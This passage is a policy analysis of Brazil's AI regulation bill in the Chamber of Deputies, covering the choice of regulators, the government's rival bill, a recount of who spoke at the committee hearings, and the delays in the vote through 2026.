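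At the same hearing, Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders described fake videos in which the newsreader William Bonner endorsed candidates for local councils. The association's label for commercial content would not cover these videos, but Brant's identifier would, and his liability rule might too if the videos broke criminal law. His approach is narrower than the association's but would do more against this kind of abuse, and the association could adopt it without giving up anything important.

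### Who should regulate?

Brasscom wanted sector agencies to apply the law under general guidelines. The ANPD had asked in 2024 for a hybrid system, with sector agencies working under a central coordinator. In its *PL 2338* (2024), the ANPD offered to take that role, arguing that data protection applies to both the public and private sectors. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the argument has some merit, since hospitals, banks and employers may all buy similar software.

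The Senate text already combines the two. The remaining dispute is over who prevails when regulators disagree, and the association changed its emphasis on this question during 2025. In its account of the June hearing, it praised the SIA for coordinating agencies "within their respective areas of competence". By September, it wanted the ANPD to have the final say over those agencies.

This addresses a weakness in Brasscom's model. If the central bank and the ANPD give a lender incompatible instructions, general guidelines won't settle which one the lender must obey. But the association's own examples from June favour the sector agencies. The central bank created Pix, and health and aviation have regulators who know their industries. A better compromise would let the ANPD settle conflicts between regulators without giving it a general power to take over their cases.

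Rodrigues and colleagues report that speakers at the hearings disagreed over whether to create a new regulator or strengthen the ANPD and Anatel, the telecommunications agency.

### The government's complementary bill

President Lula then sent Congress a different proposal, Bill PL 6237/2025, which would create the SIA through a separate law (Baumert, 2025, *Brazilian president submits new AI governance framework to Congress*). The Chamber received the bill on 8 December 2025.

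The government sent its own bill partly for a constitutional reason. Only the president may propose a law that creates bodies in the federal executive, and a senator proposed PL 2338/2023. A company facing a fine could therefore ask a court to strike down the part of the law that set up the regulators. The president's signature does not fix this problem, known as a defect of initiative. According to CGI.br, the committee of government, business, academic and civil-society members that sets guidelines for Brazil's internet, the government meant its bill to complement PL 2338/2023 and avoid this defect.

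But the government's bill also moves power towards ministers. Article 1 of Presidência da República's *Institui o Sistema Nacional para Desenvolvimento, Regulação e Governança de Inteligência Artificial* (2025) would make a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA) the highest body on AI policy. The executive would establish the council by regulation, and its members would be the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD. It would formulate, coordinate and supervise national AI policy. The SIA would also include the ANPD, other public bodies and two committees with experts and civil-society representatives, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance* (2025).

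In the Senate text, the ANPD coordinates the system. The government's bill places a council above the ANPD. The ANPD's head could be one of the council's six members, and the other five would be ministers whom the president can dismiss. This arrangement has some merit, because decisions about data centres, research and public investment are political, and a data protection regulator has no special competence to make them. Supervising policy is also different from deciding individual cases, so the ANPD might keep its independence in enforcement.

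The risk is greatest where the government uses AI. A speaker at the hearing on 16 September 2025 counted 117 AI solutions in 42 federal bodies, according to Carneiro and Fernandes's summary. Ministers on the council would oversee policy for systems that their own ministries run. If a minister wanted to expand automated checks on welfare claims, the ANPD's head might have to argue for stricter rules against colleagues who wanted the savings.

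The association sent its proposals three months before the government's bill, so they respond to the Senate's design. They still imply an objection to a council of ministers, which would make the ANPD's authority less secure. But the proposals do not solve the constitutional problem. They would add to the ANPD's powers through a bill introduced by a senator, which gives a company more to challenge. Putting those powers in the government's bill would be safer, provided the president agreed to them.

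That would also change which house has the final say. Bills from the president start in the Chamber, which decides whether to accept the Senate's amendments. If PL 6237/2025 remains a separate bill, the deputies would have the final say on the regulators, while the senators would keep it on the rights and duties in PL 2338/2023. The association would then need to win the argument over the ANPD in the Chamber, because it could not rely on the Senate to restore the earlier design.

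The government still wanted a law when it set its priorities for the end of 2026, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026). But it hasn't always wanted the same law. Durigan stressed flexibility, Brant asked for stricter rules on deepfakes, and the president's bill would put ministers above the ANPD, the regulator that had asked to coordinate the system. The executive can be an ally on most of the association's demands, but it may be the main opponent on the ANPD's independence.

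## Who was heard, and why has the vote been delayed?

The special committee held its last public hearing on 30 September 2025, and by 5 October the association had drafted a study of who spoke. Rodrigues and colleagues asked how well the hearings represented different sectors and whether they raised themes that the Senate had not explored in depth. They found that the private sector supplied 33.1 per cent of the speakers, government 27.7 per cent, civil society 21.6 per cent, and the technical and scientific community 15 per cent.

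The team followed the hearings, summarised the speeches in spreadsheets and later checked its notes against the Chamber's minutes. It assigned each speaker to one sector, using the affiliation on the official list of participants, so a professor who also advises a company counts only once. The final compilation and writing took five days, which may explain some of the mistakes.

The conclusion departs slightly from the disclaimer that the study is not the association's position. It describes Data Privacy Brasil as "reiterating" that Brazil's model should follow the constitutional principles of dignity and equality, and it warns against surrendering to the logic of the market. The association also took part in the debate through Bioni, who spoke on 10 June. This doesn't make the count wrong, and anyone can check it against the speakers named in the appendix.

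### Counting the speakers again

The published shares add up to only 97.4 per cent because the technical and scientific group's share is wrongly given as 15 per cent. It averages 17.6 per cent in the study's own tables, which brings the total to 100.

The shares are also averages of the percentages at eleven hearings, so a hearing with five speakers counts as much as one with eight. On 9 September, four of the five speakers were from civil society, and that hearing accounts for about a third of civil society's overall share. A head count gives 71 speakers: 24 private, 21 from government, 14 from civil society and 12 from the technical group.

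The tables also omit a whole hearing. They skip from 9 to 16 September, but Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), the official transcript, records one on 10 September with seven guests. Two were João Brant, from the government, and Diogo Cortiz, a university researcher. The other five came from the journalists' federation Fenaj, Reporters Without Borders, the technology institute ITS, the digital-journalism association Ajor, and Interartis, which manages actors' rights. Rodrigues and colleagues would probably have counted all five as civil society, so the omission makes civil society look less well represented than it was.

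It seems to be the only gap up to that point. The Chamber counts the 10 September hearing as the committee's twelfth meeting, and the two opening meetings in May and the study's nine earlier hearings account for the first eleven.

Some of the classifications have the opposite effect. Under the study's rule, a non-profit association whose members all come from industry belongs to the private sector. But Conexis, which represents telecoms operators, appears as civil society in one table and as private in another. The study also counts Pró-Música Brasil, which represents record companies, and SNEL, the book publishers' union, as civil society, although the rule should apply to them too.

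| Method | Private | Government | Civil society | Technical and scientific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published shares | 33.1% | 27.7% | 21.6% | 15% |
| Corrected average | 33.1% | 27.7% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| Head count, 71 speakers | 33.8% | 29.6% | 19.7% | 16.9% |
| With 10 September, 78 speakers | 30.8% | 28.2% | 24.4% | 16.7% |
| Same, with the three industry bodies as private | 34.6% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |

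The private sector comes first in every tally, so the study's main finding holds. Its lead over civil society ranges from about 6 to 14 percentage points, depending mostly on how civil society is defined. Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledge that the category's boundary is unclear, and they did not examine whether each organisation represents the people it claims to speak for.

A head count probably also shows roughly how speaking time was divided, because each guest on 10 September had up to ten minutes. Each deputy who registered to ask questions had three. The count doesn't measure influence well, since a ministry official or a bank lobbyist can usually get another meeting.

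### Where civil society was missing

There is a more serious imbalance between subjects, which the overall shares don't show. Once the missing hearing is included, 11 of the 19 civil-society speakers appeared at the three hearings on generative AI and copyright. Most of them represented people or companies with a direct interest in payment for their work. They had good reason to be there, but a record company can't speak for people denied benefits by a welfare agency's software.

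Five other hearings dealt with competitiveness, infrastructure and the use of AI in public services and critical infrastructure. Of their 34 speakers, the study counts only one, from Conexis, as civil society. No consumer group or digital-rights organisation spoke at any of them. Pablo Nunes, a public security researcher, spoke on 30 September, but the study puts him in the technical group.

The Câmara dos Deputados work plan reserved places for civil society, but according to the study, no civil-society speakers appeared at the three hearings between 12 and 26 August. The committee may have treated the business confederations as civil society, which would formally satisfy the plan.

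Getting a place also depended on the deputies. The hearing of 10 September took place because six of them had requested it, and Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders thanked one, Orlando Silva, for including her organisation. An organisation with no deputy to ask for it would have had more difficulty, which favours those that already have people in Brasília, including Data Privacy Brasil.

On their second question, Rodrigues and colleagues identified several themes as new, including digital sovereignty for individual states, with an AI model developed in Piauí as the example, shared computing infrastructure for start-ups and small companies, and digital bioethics committees modelled on Brazil's existing research-ethics committees. The committees would add independent review to the bill, because they could assess a medical system before a hospital used it. The Senate text leaves the impact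 assessment to the developer or the hospital.

The test for novelty was weak, however. A theme counted as new if it was absent from the Senate's final report, so the list may include ideas that senators discussed at length but didn't adopt.

### The seminars and the open letter

The committee moved on to regional seminars on 10 October. At the first, its chair, Luísa Canziani, said the seminars would explore "success cases" of AI use in Brazil. A deputy who has heard only about discrimination and fraud may need to see a useful system. But the seminars were a poor substitute for the voices missing from the hearings, because success cases are unlikely to include people harmed by AI.

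Carneiro and Fernandes write that at the Fortaleza seminar, the day before Ribeiro's report was due, deputy Luizianne Lins was still explaining to the public how bills move through the Chamber.

On 10 December the Rights on the Net Coalition published an open letter to the deputies, reproduced in Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* (2025). Its 49 signatories included Data Privacy Brasil, the consumer institute IDEC, dubbing artists, film editors, street vendors and several university laboratories. The signatories asked Ribeiro to release the text of his report and give civil society time to study any changes to the Senate text.

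This was a modest and reasonable request. A vote was planned before the end of the year, and the signatories had reason to fear that a long report would appear only a few days before it. The association's own proposals show that a small change of wording can undo the purpose of an article, and such problems take time to find. But the letter also asked the committee to finish its work quickly, so a deputy could decide that a weekend was enough time. The letter would have been stronger if it had named a minimum period, such as thirty days.

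To show why regulation was urgent, the signatories pointed to the detention of black people after facial-recognition errors, with error rates "over 90 percent in false correspondence". It isn't clear whether this figure is the share of alerts that are wrong or the share of all scanned people who are misidentified. Suppose a system scans 100,000 people and flags 100, of whom only ten are wanted. Then 90 per cent of the alerts are wrong, but the system has misidentified fewer than one person in a thousand. The police would still stop ninety innocent people, so the concern is justified on either reading. But a deputy would be wrong to conclude that the system misidentifies 90 per cent of faces.

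The letter also cited cybersecurity reports that AI-assisted scams grew by more than 300 per cent between 2022 and 2024. It asked for independent audits with civil-society participation, specific rules for AI in criminal justice, and payment for copyright holders. Some of these demands go further than the association's September proposals, which is normal when 49 organisations have to agree on a letter.

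### Was the complaint about representation fair?

The signatories called the space for civil society "extremely limited" and asked for numerically equal, or at least balanced, panels. They cited the 10 June hearing as an example, which had one woman, one member of a civil-society organisation, and no black or indigenous speakers.

The association's study counts two civil-society speakers that day, Bioni and Cleber Zanchettin of the Brazilian Computer Society. The signatories evidently didn't count Zanchettin, which is defensible because a scientific society could just as well belong to the technical group. The association put its name to both counts within about two months and should have explained the difference, since an opponent could use it to cast doubt on the whole complaint.

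An equal split among the four groups would give each 25 per cent of the places. Civil society had 24.4 per cent on the broadest count, so the letter's complaint is overstated if it is about total numbers. On the stricter count it had 20.5 per cent, a modest shortfall. The signatories would have had a much better argument by pointing to the 34 speakers on competitiveness, infrastructure and public services.

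The first hearing was also an unfavourable example of gender balance. A week later, three of the seven speakers were women. But on 10 September Canziani introduced Barbosa as the "female representative" on a panel of three, and only one of the four speakers on the next panel was a woman. Rodrigues and colleagues don't record speakers' gender or race, so we can't tell from their study how far the problem extended. Both would have been worth recording for a bill that deals with discrimination, and recording gender, at least, would have taken little extra work.

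### Why was there no vote in June 2026?

Ribeiro's report did not appear in time for a vote in 2025. In an interview on the weekend of 6 and 7 June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, gave a new timetable, saying he would work for a committee vote by 9 June and a vote of the full house by the end of the month. He thought it possible to combine freedom with some form of accountability, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda* (Sobreira, 2026) lists AI among the main items on Congress's agenda for that week, along with the age of criminal responsibility and the central bank.

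On 9 June, Motta ruled out a vote that week, saying that Ribeiro was still drafting the report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*) and that the bill could advance only after talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*).

The first reason doesn't explain much. The report was already more than six months late, and Motta didn't need to wait until the day of the planned vote to learn that it was unfinished. Either something went wrong over those few days or the timetable was never realistic. The timetable may have been meant to pressure Ribeiro and the party leaders.

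The second reason is better, because deputies who ignore the Senate could spend months on changes that the senators then reject. An agreement in advance would avoid this. It would also let the two houses settle how to divide power between the ANPD and the other regulators, on which the government had by then sent its own bill.

But an early agreement makes the open letter's request more important. If leaders of both houses negotiate a text in private and publish it only once they agree, civil society will see it when neither house wants to reopen it. A week to study a draft that can still change would be more useful than thirty days to study a finished agreement. The association and its allies would do better to ask for the draft that the two houses are negotiating from.

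A week after the postponement, Ribeiro was asking Congress to give priority to a separate bill offering incentives for investment in data centres. Sobreira (2026) reports in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* that he ruled out putting the incentives in the AI bill. Keeping them out spares the AI bill a dispute about taxes, and the rapporteur has good reason to avoid further disputes while his report is unfinished.

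However, it has a drawback for the association, which proposed its disclosure duty for data centres as part of the AI bill. If Congress passes the incentives first, companies could claim the tax breaks before any such duty exists. Supporters of data centres would also have one less reason to vote for the AI bill. The association could respond by proposing the same duty in the incentives bill.

### The election and the smaller bills

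By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Brazilians would be electing a president, all the deputies and two-thirds of the senators. Few deputies would have wanted to defend a complicated law during the campaign when opponents could call it censorship, and many would have been away from Brasília.

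Despite the delay, the campaign still has rules on AI. Startupi describes the Superior Electoral Court's requirements for 2026 as immediate and severe. The court can therefore deal with some of the faked campaign content that the open letter warned about, but its rules cover only elections and don't protect someone refused a job or a benefit.

Meanwhile, the Chamber's permanent Committee on Science, Technology and Innovation approved two narrower bills. One, passed on 23 June, covers the rights of AI consumers. It includes transparency duties, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data, and audits against algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Mann (2026) was enthusiastic about the bill in *Brazil Advances AI Consumer Protection Rules With Real Teeth*, but a committee's approval is an early step.

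If it became law, the consumer bill could help the borrower from the earlier example, because a right to human review for consumers might cover him whether or not credit counts as an "essential" service. The bill would presumably not help the welfare applicant, who is not a consumer in the ordinary sense.

In August the same committee approved PL 6706/25, by deputy Amom Mandel, in a version rewritten by Duda Ramos. It would amend Brazil's internet law, the Marco Civil, to make clear that rules on data protection and processing also apply to data used by AI systems, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. This would be useful against a company that argues that training a model is exempt. But the association complains that the existing rules are too weak when a company relies on legitimate interest, and confirming that they apply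 to AI would not strengthen them.

Small bills like these are easier to pass because each has fewer opponents. But they could weaken support for the general law, since a deputy who has voted for consumer rights and data protection in AI can say that Congress has already acted. The hardest parts of PL 2338/2023, such as the impact assessment and the coordination of regulators, would then have the fewest supporters.

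### Where the bill stood in November 2026

The elections passed without a vote in the Chamber. The bill was still stalled there on 23 November, according to Leitão's opinion column *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (2026). Leitão blames a group of deputies aligned with the large technology companies. He says their strategy is to delay the vote for as long as possible, then strip the text of substance and leave the difficult subjects to later regulation.

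Most of Leitão's evidence concerns another bill, PL 4675/2025, which would let the competition authority Cade supervise the largest digital companies. Deputy Nikolas Ferreira celebrated when that bill came off the agenda. The industry associations Conselho Digital and Alai delivered letters opposing it to deputies' offices, and twenty Republican members of the US Congress asked the White House to raise it in trade talks. Leitão cites no comparable letter or meeting about the AI bill.

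His explanation is still plausible, because many of the same companies would have to comply with both laws, and Alai had also sent a speaker to the AI committee's last hearing. But the AI bill had enough other problems to stall without a campaign against it. The report was unfinished, the Senate had to agree, the government had a rival design, and there was an election. Lobbying may have made each of these harder to overcome, but there isn't enough evidence to call it the main cause.

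By then, the association had also joined the dispute over the competition bill. In June it wrote to the bill's rapporteur, Aliel Machado, asking for more transparency, data protection and public participation, according to *Data Privacy Brasil maior integração do PL de Mercados Digitais* (Coutinho, 2026). The bill was already under an urgent procedure and awaiting a vote of the full house, so it made sense to work on it while the vote on the AI bill was delayed.

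The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. Under the Chamber's internal rules, a bill from the Senate carries over to the next legislature, but a temporary committee is dissolved. If the deputies don't vote before then, the next president of the Chamber will have to create a new committee or send the bill by another route, possibly with a different rapporteur. Any agreement with the Senate would also need support from senators who were not in office when the leaders negotiated it.
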